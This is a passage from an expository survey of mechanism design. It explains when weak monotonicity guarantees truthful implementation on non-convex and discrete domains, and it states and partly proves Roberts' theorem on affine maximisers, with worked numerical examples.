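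At every point on the segment from $P$ to $Q$, $b$ is worth exactly 1 more than $a$. Since $P$ gets $a$ and the other points get $b$, $b$ must cost exactly 1 more than $a$. In the same way, the segment from $P$ to $R$ implies that $a$ must cost exactly 1 more than $c$. So $b$ costs 2 more than $c$. But an agent with valuation $Q$ gets $b$ and values $c$ more, so this agent would lie to get $c$.

### Which domains are safe for lotteries

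These failures are part of a general pattern. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that if a domain has at least two dimensions and its closure (the domain plus its limit points) is not convex, then some weakly monotone rule on it is not implementable. The rule chooses among finitely many lotteries, which may leave some probability unassigned. For such rules, weak monotonicity does guarantee implementability on every domain that is one-dimensional or has a convex closure, so these are exactly the domains where it is sufficient. On other domains, a weakly monotone rule may still be implementable, but passing the pairwise test does not guarantee it.

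In two dimensions, the proof adapts the rule for the punctured plane to a domain whose closure is not convex. Such a domain contains three valuations whose triangle has a small disc inside it that contains no point of the domain. Otherwise the domain would come arbitrarily close to every point of every triangle with vertices in the domain, and its closure would be convex. Ashlagi and colleagues place a tiny triangle inside the disc and turn it so that the extensions of its three sides pass through the three valuations. The rule for the punctured plane, stretched and rotated to match, is then defined on the whole domain, and the three valuations lie on its three borders, so they form a negative cycle. This works even if the domain consists of two separate discs.

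In three dimensions, a thick hollow shell is not convex, but any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the shell. Triangles inside the shell can fill such a loop, so under a weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes, the changes in utility around it must sum to zero. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore use a loop that jumps across the hollow. Two valuations on opposite sides get the same lottery, so they must face the same price, which determines the difference between their utilities. Ashlagi and colleagues choose the rule so that adding up the changes in utility along a path around the hollow gives a different value for that difference.

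The condition changes slightly for ordinary lotteries, which must assign all the probability. Adding 10 to an agent's value for every alternative then raises its value for every lottery by 10, so its preferences among lotteries don't change. Ashlagi and colleagues subtract each valuation's average from its entries, which turns $(5, 1, 0)$ into $(3, -1, -2)$. They prove that the original domain is safe for ordinary lotteries exactly when this projected domain is safe for lotteries that may leave probability unassigned.

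One half of the proof starts with a bad rule on the projected domain and divides any unassigned probability equally among the alternatives, which gives a bad rule with ordinary lotteries. The agent's projected values add up to zero, so these equal shares are together worth nothing to it, just as the unassigned probability was.

The projection of a non-convex domain can be convex. One example is the domain of all lists of three values in which the lowest value is 0. It contains $(0, 2, 2)$ and $(2, 0, 2)$ but not their average, $(1, 1, 2)$, so it is not convex. Some rule that leaves probability unassigned is therefore weakly monotone on this domain but cannot be made truthful with payments. Subtracting the lowest value from any list of three numbers gives a member of the domain, so the projected domain is the whole plane of lists that add up to zero. That plane is convex, so weak monotonicity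 is enough for ordinary lotteries.

*Interdependent Public Projects* applies the converse to projects whose value to a citizen depends partly on what other citizens know. It identifies the class of valuations for which a citizen's possible values form a convex set once the others' information is fixed. Any broader class includes examples where weak monotonicity is not sufficient, except when a single number describes the citizen.

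### Infinitely many outcomes

Convexity is not enough if the rule can use infinitely many lotteries. The supplement by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example with one buyer and two identical units. The buyer values the first unit at $v_1$ and the second at $v_2$, and both values can be anything from 0 to 1, so the domain is a square. The rule sets the chance of getting at least one unit and the chance of getting both at

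$$G(v) = \tfrac13\,(v_1 + 2v_2,\; v_2).$$

If the values change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the inner product in the pairwise test is

$$\tfrac13\big[(d_1 + 2d_2)\,d_1 + d_2^2\big] = \tfrac13\,(d_1 + d_2)^2,$$

which is never negative, so the rule is weakly monotone. But the rule lacks the symmetry that truthful payments require of smooth rules, because the value of the second unit affects the chance of getting the first, while the value of the first does not affect the chance of getting the second.

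The buyer's total utility gain from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ depends on which edges of the square we follow. If $v_1$ rises first, the gain is $\tfrac16$ on each edge, or $\tfrac13$ in total. If $v_2$ rises first, it is $\tfrac16$ on the first edge and $\tfrac56$ on the second, or 1 in total. A buyer with values $(1,1)$ cannot have both utilities.

Three reports are enough to form a negative cycle. In the last column, the buyer with values $(0, \tfrac12)$ takes the lottery meant for $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, the buyer with values $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ takes the one meant for $(0,1)$, and the buyer with values $(0,1)$ takes the one meant for $(0, \tfrac12)$.

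| Buyer's values | Chance of at least one unit | Chance of both | Value of own lottery | Value after the reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac16$ | $\tfrac{4}{48}$ | $\tfrac{2}{48}$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac{16}{48}$ | $\tfrac{8}{48}$ |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac{1}{12}$ | $\tfrac{9}{48}$ | $\tfrac{20}{48}$ |
| Total | | | $\tfrac{29}{48}$ | $\tfrac{30}{48}$ |

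The total rises by $\tfrac{1}{48}$, so the cycle has length $-\tfrac{1}{48}$.

If the probabilities are rounded finely enough, the cycle is still negative, so payments still cannot make the rule truthful. Because the rounded rule uses finitely many lotteries and the square is convex, it must also fail the pairwise test somewhere. The original rule passes that test with equality whenever one value rises by as much as the other falls, so even a small rounding error can cause a violation.

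Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a seller of several products can sometimes earn strictly more with lotteries than with deterministic rules. They add that, as far as they knew, the auctions recently proposed for practical use were deterministic except for ties.

### Deterministic rules on non-convex domains

A deterministic rule has fewer possible outcomes than a rule that can use any lottery, so, depending on the domain, weak monotonicity may be enough for deterministic rules even where it is not enough for rules that use lotteries. *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains* (Mishra and Roy, 2013) studies agents who value all acceptable alternatives equally and the rest at zero. One agent may value $a$ and $b$ at 2 each and $c$ at 0, and another may value $a$ and $c$ at 3 each and $b$ at 0. The average of the two valuations is $(2.5, 1, 1.5)$, which no such agent could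 have, so the domain is not convex.

Mishra and Roy show that weak monotonicity is not sufficient on these domains. Suppose, for example, that an airline has a flight on Tuesday and another on Wednesday, and uses the following rule for a traveller who needs at most one of them.

| Acceptable flights | What the traveller gets |
|---|---|
| Tuesday only | Tuesday if the value is above 5, otherwise nothing |
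| Wednesday only | Wednesday if the value is at least 3, otherwise nothing |
| Either | Nothing below 3, Wednesday from 3 to 5, Tuesday above 5 |

Every pair of reports satisfies weak monotonicity, but no payments make the rule truthful. A traveller who can only fly on Tuesday and has a value of 5 gets nothing, so the Tuesday flight must cost at least 5 more than getting nothing. A traveller who can only fly on Wednesday and has a value of 3 gets a seat, so the Wednesday flight can cost at most 3 more than getting nothing. The Tuesday flight therefore costs at least 2 more than the Wednesday flight. A flexible traveller with a value of 6 gets the Tuesday flight, and would do better by claiming to be free only on Wednesday with a value of 3.

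This failure appears in a cycle of three reports. Mishra and Roy prove that on a large class of these domains, checking cycles of up to three reports is enough, however many alternatives there are. They use this to work out the revenue-maximising way to sell objects to buyers who each want one object and consider only some of the objects acceptable.

Weak monotonicity may also not be enough when values are in whole dollars. Suppose an agent's values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ can be any whole numbers. If $b$ is worth less than $a$, the rule chooses $c$ when $c$ is worth at least 2 more than $a$, and $a$ otherwise. If $b$ is worth at least as much as $a$, the rule chooses whichever of $b$ and $c$ is worth more, with ties going to $c$ unless all three values are equal, in which case it chooses $b$.

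This rule is also weakly monotone. But an agent with values $(0,0,0)$ gets $b$, so $b$ cannot cost more than $a$. An agent with values $(0,1,1)$ gets $c$, so $c$ cannot cost more than $b$. An agent with values $(1,0,2)$ gets $a$, so $a$ must cost at least 1 less than $c$. No prices satisfy all three conditions. If fractional values were possible, any extension of the rule to them would violate weak monotonicity.

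Weak monotonicity is still both necessary and sufficient in some discrete domains. Mu'alem and Schapira (2008) identified such domains in *Mechanism design over discrete domains*. As far as they knew, theirs was the first such result for discrete domains.

**Single-peaked preferences.** Suppose the alternatives lie in a fixed order, such as left, centre and right, and each agent's value falls with distance from a favourite in either direction. The valuations $(4, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 4)$ are both single-peaked, but their average, $(2, 1, 2)$, dips in the middle, so the domain is not convex. Mishra, Pramanik and Roy, in *Implementation in multidimensional domains with ordinal restrictions*, prove that weak monotonicity is still enough for deterministic rules.

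Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy's approach helps to explain why. Although the line between two valuations may leave the domain, there may be another valuation with the same outcome as one of them that a straight line can reach. Suppose the rule chooses left at $(4,1,0)$ and right at $(0,1,4)$. It must also choose right at $(0,13,17)$, because right's advantages over left and centre are both larger there than at $(0,1,4)$. On the line from $(4,1,0)$ to $(0,13,17)$, the favourite moves from left to centre to right, and every valuation with a single favourite is single-peaked.

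Such lines let us build the limits on prices from local ones. Let the region of an alternative $k$ be the set $D_k$ from the proof for convex domains, which includes its border. As in that proof, the surcharges between regions that share a valuation are consistent. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy show that if every loop in the domain can be shrunk to a point within it and each region is in one piece, then triples of regions that share a valuation can fill any loop of neighbouring regions, so all surcharges between neighbours are consistent. The straight lines then extend the result to regions that do not touch. In the V-shaped example, the region of $c$ consists only of the two tips, $Q$ and $R$, so it is not in one piece.

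### Gross substitutes

Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy apply their theorem to gross substitutes valuations, which economists often use to model markets with several goods. A buyer's valuation satisfies gross substitutes if raising the prices of some goods never reduces the buyer's demand for the others.

Suppose three goods, $A$, $B$ and $C$, are worth 20 each on their own. One buyer regards $A$ and $B$ as interchangeable and wants only one of them, and another regards $A$ and $C$ the same way. For each buyer, the remaining good adds 20. Both valuations satisfy the gross substitutes condition. Under the average of the two valuations, $AB$ and $AC$ are worth 30, and $BC$ and $ABC$ are worth 40. If $A$ is priced at 9 and $B$ and $C$ at 14 each, a buyer with this average valuation buys $B$ and $C$, for a gain of 12. If the price of $B$ rises to 18, the buyer switches to $A$ alone, for a gain of 11,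 and stops buying $C$ although its price has not changed. The average therefore violates gross substitutes, so the domain of valuations that satisfy the condition is not convex.

Weak monotonicity is still sufficient for deterministic rules that choose a bundle for the buyer. The proof relies on additive valuations, in which a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. Averaging an additive valuation with a gross substitutes valuation has the same effect on demand as shifting and rescaling the prices, so the result still satisfies gross substitutes. The straight line from an additive valuation to any other valuation in the domain therefore stays in the domain. For each bundle that the rule uses, the region of valuations at which the rule chooses it also contains an additive valuation with very high values for the goods in the bundle and very negative values for the rest. These additive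 valuations connect all the regions.

Ashlagi and colleagues, on the other hand, name gross substitutes as a domain where weak monotonicity is not sufficient. The two results are compatible because theirs allows lotteries. An example with three goods shows what lotteries add. Consider three coin flips:

- Flip 1 gives the buyer $A$ and $B$, or else $C$.
- Flip 2 gives the buyer $A$ and $C$, or else $B$.
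- Flip 3 gives the buyer $B$ and $C$, or else $A$.

For three goods, gross substitutes implies that the best two flips always tie. We can therefore describe a rule by saying which flip is worst and how far it falls below the other two.

| Worst flip | Smaller gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| None, all tie | Flip 3 | |
| Flip 1 | Flip 3 if the gap is below 1 | Flip 2 if it is at least 1 |
| Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 3 |
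| Flip 3 | Flip 1 or flip 3, with equal chances, if the gap is at most 1 | Flip 2 if it is above 1 |

This rule is weakly monotone on the whole domain, but it is not implementable. Suppose three buyers each value every good at 10 on its own. The first values a bundle at the sum of its parts. The second values any bundle containing both $B$ and $C$ at 2 less than that sum, and the third values any bundle containing both $A$ and $B$ at 2 less.

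| Buyer | Value of flips 1, 2, 3 | Gets | Value | After the reshuffle | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 15, 15, 15 | Flip 3 | 15 | Flip 1 or 3 | 15 |
| $B$ and $C$ overlap | 15, 15, 14 | Flip 1 or 3 | 14.5 | Flip 2 | 15 |
| $A$ and $B$ overlap | 14, 15, 15 | Flip 2 | 15 | Flip 3 | 15 |
| Total | | | 44.5 | | 45 |

No two of these buyers can raise their total value by swapping lotteries, but all three can by passing them around. An additive buyer can strongly prefer one bundle to all others, but values every flip at half the total value of the three goods. Additive valuations therefore no longer connect the regions, so the proof for deterministic rules fails here.

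## Roberts' theorem: what it says

Roberts' theorem gives a single formula, with a few adjustable constants, in place of tests applied to one rule at a time. If an agent's values can be any numbers, every truthful deterministic rule that can choose among three or more alternatives fits that formula.

### Affine maximisers

An affine maximiser gives each agent $i$ a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$, with at least one weight positive, and each alternative $a$ a bonus $\gamma(a)$, which may be negative. It chooses an alternative with the highest score

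$$\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(a) + \gamma(a).$$

The designer sets the weights and bonuses in advance, so they cannot depend on the reports. The VCG mechanism is the case where every weight is 1 and every bonus is 0.

In the earlier VCG example, agent 1 values $(x, y, z)$ at $(10, 6, 0)$ and agent 2 values them at $(0, 5, 8)$. Suppose agent 1 has weight 2, agent 2 has weight 1, and $y$ has a bonus of 4.

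| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value, doubled | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Agent 2's value | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Bonus | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Score | 20 | **21** | 8 |
| Price to agent 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1's value minus price | 5.5 | **6** | −0.5 |
| Price to agent 2 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Agent 2's value minus price | 0 | **1** | −12 |

As in VCG, each agent pays for the loss its presence causes, but here the loss is measured in points of score. Without agent 1, the scores would be 0, 9 and 8. The rule would still choose $y$, so agent 1 pays nothing. Without agent 2, the scores would be 20, 16 and 0, and the rule would choose $x$. Moving the choice to $y$ lowers this score by 4 points, so agent 2 pays 4.

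An agent's weight converts points into money. A dollar of agent 1's value adds two points to the score, so agent 1 pays half a dollar for each point lost. Choosing $x$ would cost 9 points, which makes its price 4.5. In general, the price of $a$ to an agent with a positive weight is

$$p_i(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Big[\max_b \Big(\sum_{j \ne i} \lambda_j v_j(b) + \gamma(b)\Big) - \Big(\sum_{j \ne i} \lambda_j v_j(a) + \gamma(a)\Big)\Big].$$

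Agent $i$'s value $v_i(a)$ minus this price equals the score of $a$ minus a number that agent $i$ cannot influence, all divided by $\lambda_i$. In the table, agent 1's value minus price is the score minus 9, divided by 2, and agent 2's is the score minus 20. The alternative with the highest score therefore gives each agent the highest value minus price, and the rule chooses it when the agent reports honestly. An agent with weight zero needs no payment as long as its report never affects the choice.

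### What weights and bonuses can do

If only one agent has a positive weight and there are no bonuses, that agent is a dictator who gets their favourite alternative for free. With bonuses, the dictator faces a list of prices that doesn't depend on what the others report. For example, if the dictator's weight is 1, bonuses of 0, −3 and −5 give prices of 0, 3 and 5.

A reserve price is a bonus on the outcome where the seller keeps the item. Suppose that bonus is 0.5 and two bidders offer 0.8 and 0.3. The first bidder wins with a score of 0.8 and pays 0.5, the best score without that bidder. A negative bonus can represent a cost, such as −10 for building a bridge that costs 10. Weights can favour some bidders over others. For example, a bidder with weight 2 beats a rival with weight 1 by bidding more than half the rival's bid, and pays half the rival's bid.

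If values have no upper limit, no finite penalty can rule out an alternative, because someone's value for it could outweigh the penalty. The definition of an affine maximiser allows the designer to remove the alternative from the list instead and maximise the score over those that remain.

### The theorem

Kevin Roberts proved the theorem in 1979. Suppose there are finitely many alternatives, every list of real numbers is a possible valuation for every agent, and a deterministic rule $f$ can reach at least three alternatives. If $f$ is implementable, there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, and bonuses $\gamma(a)$ such that $f$ always chooses, among the alternatives it can reach, one with the highest weighted sum of the agents' values plus its bonus. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call mechanisms with such rules weighted variants of VCG.

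The theorem derives the weighted sum from truthfulness, without assuming that the designer cares about total value or that the rule is fair or continuous. With two agents and three alternatives, the designer chooses only three numbers: the ratio of the weights, and how far the bonuses of two alternatives differ from that of the third. The rule determines the payments, apart from entry fees, because the unrestricted domain is connected.

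A weight can depend on anything the designer knows in advance, such as a household's income, but not on the values people report. The designer therefore cannot give extra weight to whoever turns out to like the decision least. This excludes every rule that does so, including the max–min rule, which a single pair of reports has already ruled out.

Extra requirements narrow the list further. A city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park may want a rule that treats the three options alike, which Mishra and Sen call neutral. Neutrality removes the bonuses, leaving only a weighted sum of values. If the planner also wants to treat the residents alike, so that exchanging two residents' reports never changes the outcome, the weights must be equal and, apart from ties, the rule must maximise total value.

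The theorem covers only deterministic rules. Tossing a coin to decide which of two agents is dictator is universally truthful, but the resulting lottery does not maximise any single weighted sum. The theorem also depends on the unrestricted domain. Mishra and Sen describe a truthful rule for two agents and three alternatives, with all values between 0 and 1, that is not an affine maximiser.

*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem beyond quasi-linear utility to a wider class of preferences, with willingness to pay in place of values. The extension also requires that nobody loses by taking part and that the mechanism never pays anyone.

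### Positive association of differences

Roberts' proof relies on a property called positive association of differences (PAD). Suppose a rule chooses $a$, and every agent's reported value for $a$ then rises by more than its value for each other alternative. PAD requires the rule to keep choosing $a$.

The plain VCG mechanism chooses $y$ in the example. Suppose agent 1's values change from $(10, 6, 0)$ to $(11, 8, 0)$ and agent 2's from $(0, 5, 8)$ to $(-5, 4, 5)$. Agent 1's value for $y$ rises the most, and agent 2's value for $y$ falls the least, so PAD requires the rule to keep choosing $y$. It does, because the totals for $x$, $y$ and $z$ are now 6, 12 and 5.

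Bikhchandani and colleagues show that every weakly monotone rule satisfies PAD. The proof replaces the old reports with the new ones, one agent at a time. Under weak monotonicity, the choice can move from $a$ to $b$ at a given step only if that agent's value for $b$ minus their value for $a$ has not fallen. Under PAD's hypothesis, this difference has fallen for every agent and every $b \neq a$, so the choice stays at $a$ throughout. Every implementable rule is weakly monotone and therefore satisfies PAD.

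PAD restricts a rule only when every agent's values move in favour of the same alternative. In the earlier example, two agents lose a service after both their values for it rise. This does not violate PAD, because agent 1's value for "both get the service" rises by 2, but so does its value for "only agent 1 gets it", and PAD applies only if the first rise is larger.

A rule can also satisfy PAD without being weakly monotone, even with a single agent. In an example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a buyer has a value between 0 and 1 for each of three identical units. The rule gives the buyer nothing if the first and third units are both worth 0, and all three otherwise.

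This rule satisfies PAD for two reasons:

- If the buyer gets three units, PAD applies only if the value of three units rises by more than the value of two. The third unit's value must then rise above 0, so the buyer still gets all three.
- If the buyer gets nothing, PAD applies only if the value of the first unit falls. It is already 0, so PAD never applies.

However, a buyer with values $(0, 1, 0)$ gets nothing, while a buyer with values $(0.01, 0, 0)$ gets all three units, which are worth 1 to the first buyer and only 0.01 to the second. The three units would have to cost at least 1 to keep the first buyer from claiming them, and at most 0.01 for the second buyer to accept them. The example works only because PAD also compares quantities that the rule never chooses. If PAD compared only zero and three units, the move from $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(0.01, 0, 0)$ would violate it.

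### Ties and agents with zero weight

Roberts also stated the converse, that every affine maximiser on the unrestricted domain is implementable. In *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012) show that this is not quite correct, because agents with zero weight may care how the rule breaks ties. They credit Rozenshtrom, who wrote a master's thesis on the subject in 1999, with noticing the problem and its solution before they did.

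In their example, the rule always chooses one of agent 1's favourite alternatives, breaking ties by choosing the one agent 2 likes least. This rule is an affine maximiser with weights 1 and 0. Suppose agent 1 values $x$ and $y$ at 5 each and $z$ at 0.

| Agent 2's value for $x$ | Agent 2's value for $y$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $y$ |
| 1 | 3 | $x$ |

To keep agent 2 honest in the first case, $x$ must cost at least 2 more than $y$. In the second case, $x$ must cost at least 2 less than $y$. No payments satisfy both conditions.

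Agents with positive weights cannot cause this problem. If two alternatives have the same score, such an agent's value minus price is the same for both, so the agent doesn't care which one wins.

The problem also shows that PAD is weaker than truthfulness on the unrestricted domain. If everyone's value for the chosen alternative rises by more than their values for the others, that alternative becomes agent 1's only favourite, so the rule keeps it and PAD holds. An example in Carbajal and colleagues' paper contradicts its introduction, which lists PAD as equivalent to truthfulness on this domain.

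Their solution is to apply the theorem again to the agents with zero weight. Fix the reports of the agents with positive weights, and consider only the tied alternatives that the remaining agents can bring about by changing their reports. The rule that these agents then face must itself be implementable:

- If only one alternative is left, there is nothing to check.
- If two are left, each remaining agent must face a cutoff, so that the rule picks the first alternative when the agent's advantage for it is above the cutoff and the second when it is below.
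- If three or more are left, the rule must be an affine maximiser for the remaining agents, with its own weights and bonuses, and the same conditions apply to its ties.

Carbajal and colleagues call such a rule a lexicographic affine maximiser. They prove that on the unrestricted domain, a rule that can reach at least three alternatives is implementable exactly when it has this form. For example, agent 1 could be a dictator, and agents 2 and 3 could use a VCG mechanism to choose among agent 1's favourite alternatives.

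A simpler way to avoid the problem is to require that the report of an agent with zero weight never change the choice, as Marchant and Mishra (2014) do in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*. This condition is sufficient for truthfulness but excludes rules like the one just described. Another is to assume that every agent can bring about every alternative whatever the others report, in which case no weight is zero and the original statement is correct. The correction affects only how a rule breaks ties, so Roberts' main conclusion that every implementable rule is an affine maximiser still holds.

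### Why there must be three alternatives

With only two alternatives, $x$ and $y$, the theorem fails. Suppose there are two agents, and let $d_i$ be agent $i$'s value for $x$ minus their value for $y$. Marchant and Mishra consider a rule that chooses $x$ if $d_1^3 + d_2 \ge 0$ and $y$ otherwise.

The rule is truthful because each agent faces a cutoff that depends only on the other's report. If $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = -5$, the sum is $8 - 5 = 3$ and the rule chooses $x$. Suppose neither agent pays anything when $y$ is chosen. Agent 1 then pays the cube root of 5 for $x$, about 1.71, which is less than its gain of 2. Agent 2 receives 8 for accepting $x$, which is more than its loss of 5.

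No choice of weights and bonus can reproduce this rule. Under an affine maximiser with a positive weight for each agent, every one-unit increase in agent 1's advantage offsets the same amount of extra opposition from agent 2. Under the cubic rule, an increase from 1 to 2 offsets 7 more units of opposition, and an increase from 2 to 3 offsets 19 more. Majority voting is another truthful rule for two alternatives that is not an affine maximiser, and it needs no payments.

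Adding a third alternative makes the cubic rule inconsistent. Suppose agent 1 values $(x, y, z)$ at $(2, 1, 0)$, agent 2 values them at $(0, 1.1, 2.2)$, and we apply the rule to each pair.

| Pair | Agent 1's advantage for the first | Agent 2's advantage for the first | Cubic sum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | $y$ |
| $y$ and $z$ | 1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | $z$ |
| $x$ and $z$ | 2 | −2.2 | 5.8 | $x$ |

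Every alternative loses to another under the cubic comparison. Mishra and Sen prove that, under an implementable rule on the unrestricted domain, an alternative that clearly loses to another can never win while the agents' values for those two stay the same. So no implementable rule can agree with the cubic comparison on all three pairs. An affine maximiser avoids such cycles because its score difference between $x$ and $z$ is the difference between $x$ and $y$ plus the difference between $y$ and $z$.

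Marchant and Mishra ask what replaces Roberts' formula when there are only two alternatives, $x$ and $y$. They assume that each agent can always bring about either alternative, and that an agent's possible advantages for $x$ over $y$ form an interval. A rule is then implementable exactly when it maximises the sum of the agents' generalised utilities. An agent's generalised advantage for $x$, meaning its generalised utility for $x$ minus that for $y$, must rise with its own advantage for $x$ and never fall when another agent's advantage rises. It can otherwise depend on everybody's values in any way.

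This is a much looser description than Roberts'. The proof that it covers every such rule sets each agent's generalised advantage equal to its actual advantage minus the cutoff it faces. The result therefore restates the cutoffs as a sum to maximise, and doesn't reduce the choice of rule to a few constants.

They recover affine maximisers by adding a condition called independence, on domains where values have no upper limit. If the rule chooses $x$ for two sets of reports and the agents' values for $x$ are swapped between the sets, the rule must still choose $x$ for at least one of the new sets, after everyone's value for $x$ is raised slightly to allow for ties. The same must hold for $y$. The cubic rule violates independence.

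| Reports | Agent 1's values for $(x, y)$ | Agent 2's values for $(x, y)$ | Cubic sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, 5)$ | 3 | $x$ |
| Case B | $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 2)$ | 1 | $x$ |
| Case A with B's values for $x$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 5)$ | −1 | $y$ |
| Case B with A's values for $x$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(0, 2)$ | −1 | $y$ |

Under an affine maximiser, the exchange leaves the sum of the two score differences unchanged, so $x$ cannot go from winning both cases to clearly losing both. *The characterization of affine maximizers on restricted domains with two alternatives* (Marchant and Mishra, 2018) gives a similar result for restricted domains that combines independence with PAD.

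### Money instead of dictators

Mishra and Sen describe Roberts' theorem as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships, but with payments the designer can give several agents positive weights, and the rule can take into account how strongly they feel. In the example at the start of this section, agent 1 likes $x$ best and agent 2 likes $z$ best, but the rule chooses $y$, which neither agent would choose as dictator.

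The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from Roberts' theorem. Suppose a truthful voting rule uses only rankings and can reach at least three alternatives. If agents report values instead, the rule can convert them into rankings, breaking ties in a fixed order. The rule is then truthful with zero payments, so by Roberts' theorem it is an affine maximiser. Payments on this domain are unique apart from entry fees, so each agent must face the same price for every alternative. If two agents had positive weights, the price difference between two alternatives for one agent would change with the other's report. Only one agent can therefore have a positive weight, and all the bonuses must be equal, so that agent is a dictator.

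### Using the theorem to find a mechanism

Because the theorem lists every candidate, it can be used to find which mechanisms satisfy further requirements. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) uses it this way for a group choosing between the status quo, which is worth 0 to everyone, and several projects that each member may like or dislike by any amount. No truthful mechanism can always maximise total value, leave nobody worse off than under the status quo, and have payments that sum to zero. The paper studies how much a designer would have to know about the members' values to get around this impossibility.

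Suppose the designer knows that the largest possible total gain is either $r$ or 0, but doesn't know who would gain or from which project. The mechanism then has to maximise total value only in those two cases, but members can still report any values. If there are at least three alternatives, including the status quo, the corrected version of Roberts' theorem implies that the rule is constant, chooses between only two alternatives, or is an affine maximiser. The first two kinds of rule would sometimes miss the best project.

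Nakamura then narrows down the weights and bonuses. Suppose $r = 100$ and the weights are 1 and 2. If the first member gains 1,000 from every project and the second loses 900, the total gain is 100, but the weighted sum is −800. With a large enough gain and loss that still total 100, the rule would keep the status quo whatever the bonuses, so the weights must be equal. The projects must also have equal bonuses, or a project worth slightly less than 100 could beat one worth 100. Only a bonus for the status quo remains, and the conditions on payments set it at $\frac{n-1}{n} r$ for $n$ members.

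With two members and $r = 100$, the bonus for the status quo is 50. If a project is worth 130 to one member and −30 to the other, the first pays 80 to the second, and both end up with 50. If the project is worth 110 to the first member, that member still pays 80 but the second receives only 60, so 20 leaves the group. If it is worth 150 to the first, the second receives 100 and the mechanism is 20 short. Nakamura proves that no rule meets all the requirements if the same mechanism also has to handle any other positive gain, so the designer needs to know the exact gain.

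## How Roberts' theorem is proved

The cubic rule, which compares two alternatives by the sign of $d_1^3 + d_2$, can produce a cycle. If agent 1 values $(x, y, z)$ at $(2, 1, 0)$ and agent 2 values them at $(0, 1.1, 2.2)$, then $y$ beats $x$, $z$ beats $y$, and $x$ beats $z$.

The cycle arises because two winning pairs of advantages can add up to a losing pair. In each pair, agent 1's advantage comes first. $y$ beats $x$ with advantages $(-1, 1.1)$, because $(-1)^3 + 1.1$ is positive, and $z$ beats $y$ with the same advantages. The advantages of $z$ over $x$ are the sum of the two pairs, $(-2, 2.2)$. But $(-2)^3 + 2.2$ is negative, so $x$ beats $z$. The proof of Roberts' theorem shows that under a truthful rule the sum of two winning pairs must also win, and that only weighted sums have this property.

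Dobzinski and Nisan describe Roberts' proof as somewhat "magical". Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2009), in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, kept its central idea and replaced most of the technical construction. Carbajal and colleagues modelled theirs on one of these two proofs. It goes as follows when there are finitely many alternatives, the rule can reach all of them, and values are unrestricted.

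### Ruling out a rival

Every truthful rule satisfies positive association of differences (PAD), which means that a chosen alternative stays chosen if every agent's value for it rises by more than their value for each other alternative. The proof needs a stronger statement that involves only two alternatives. Suppose the rule chooses $x$ at the reports $v$, and every agent's advantage for $x$ over $y$ is larger at the reports $w$. Then the rule does not choose $y$ at $w$, whatever the values of the other alternatives. Carbajal and colleagues call this monotonicity in differences.

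To prove it, suppose that the rule did choose $y$ at $w$, and construct a third set of reports, $u$, between the two.

| Reports | Agent 1's advantage for $x$ over $y$ | Agent 2's advantage for $x$ over $y$ | Other alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, where the rule chooses $x$ | 1 | −3 | Any values |
| $u$ | 2 | −2 | Far below $x$ and $y$ |
| $w$, where the rule supposedly chooses $y$ | 3 | −1 | Any values |

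From $v$ to $u$, $x$ gains on every other alternative for both agents, so by PAD the rule chooses $x$ at $u$. From $w$ to $u$, $y$ gains on every other alternative, so if the rule chose $y$ at $w$, by PAD it would also choose $y$ at $u$. But it chooses $x$ at $u$, so it does not choose $y$ at $w$.

This is the first use of the unrestricted domain, which guarantees that agents could have the values in $u$. In an auction they might not. In the earlier example, two agents' values for a service rise from 9 to 11, and the rule moves from "both get the service" to "neither does", although each agent's advantage for "both" over "neither" has risen. To block this, $u$ would have to make "only agent 1 gets the service" worth far less to agent 1 than "both get it". No such $u$ exists, because agent 1 cares only about its own service and values the two equally. Carbajal and colleagues use a three-agent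 version of this example to show that a truthful rule can violate monotonicity in differences.

### The winning advantages

For each pair of alternatives, the proof collects the advantages that are more than enough for $x$ to beat $y$. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the set of vectors $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$, with one number for each agent, for which

$$v_i(x) - v_i(y) < \alpha_i \ \text{ for every agent } i, \ \text{ at some reports } v \text{ with } f(v) = x.$$

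A vector is in $Q(x,y)$ when $x$ wins at some reports with smaller advantages over $y$. The rule therefore does not choose $y$ at any reports where the agents' advantages form a vector in $Q(x,y)$. The set is also closed under increases, because raising a vector's entries leaves it above the same winning advantages. Nath and Sen (2015), in *Affine Maximizers in Domains with Selfish Valuations*, instead collect the advantages with which $x$ actually wins, and use PAD to prove that this set is closed under increases.

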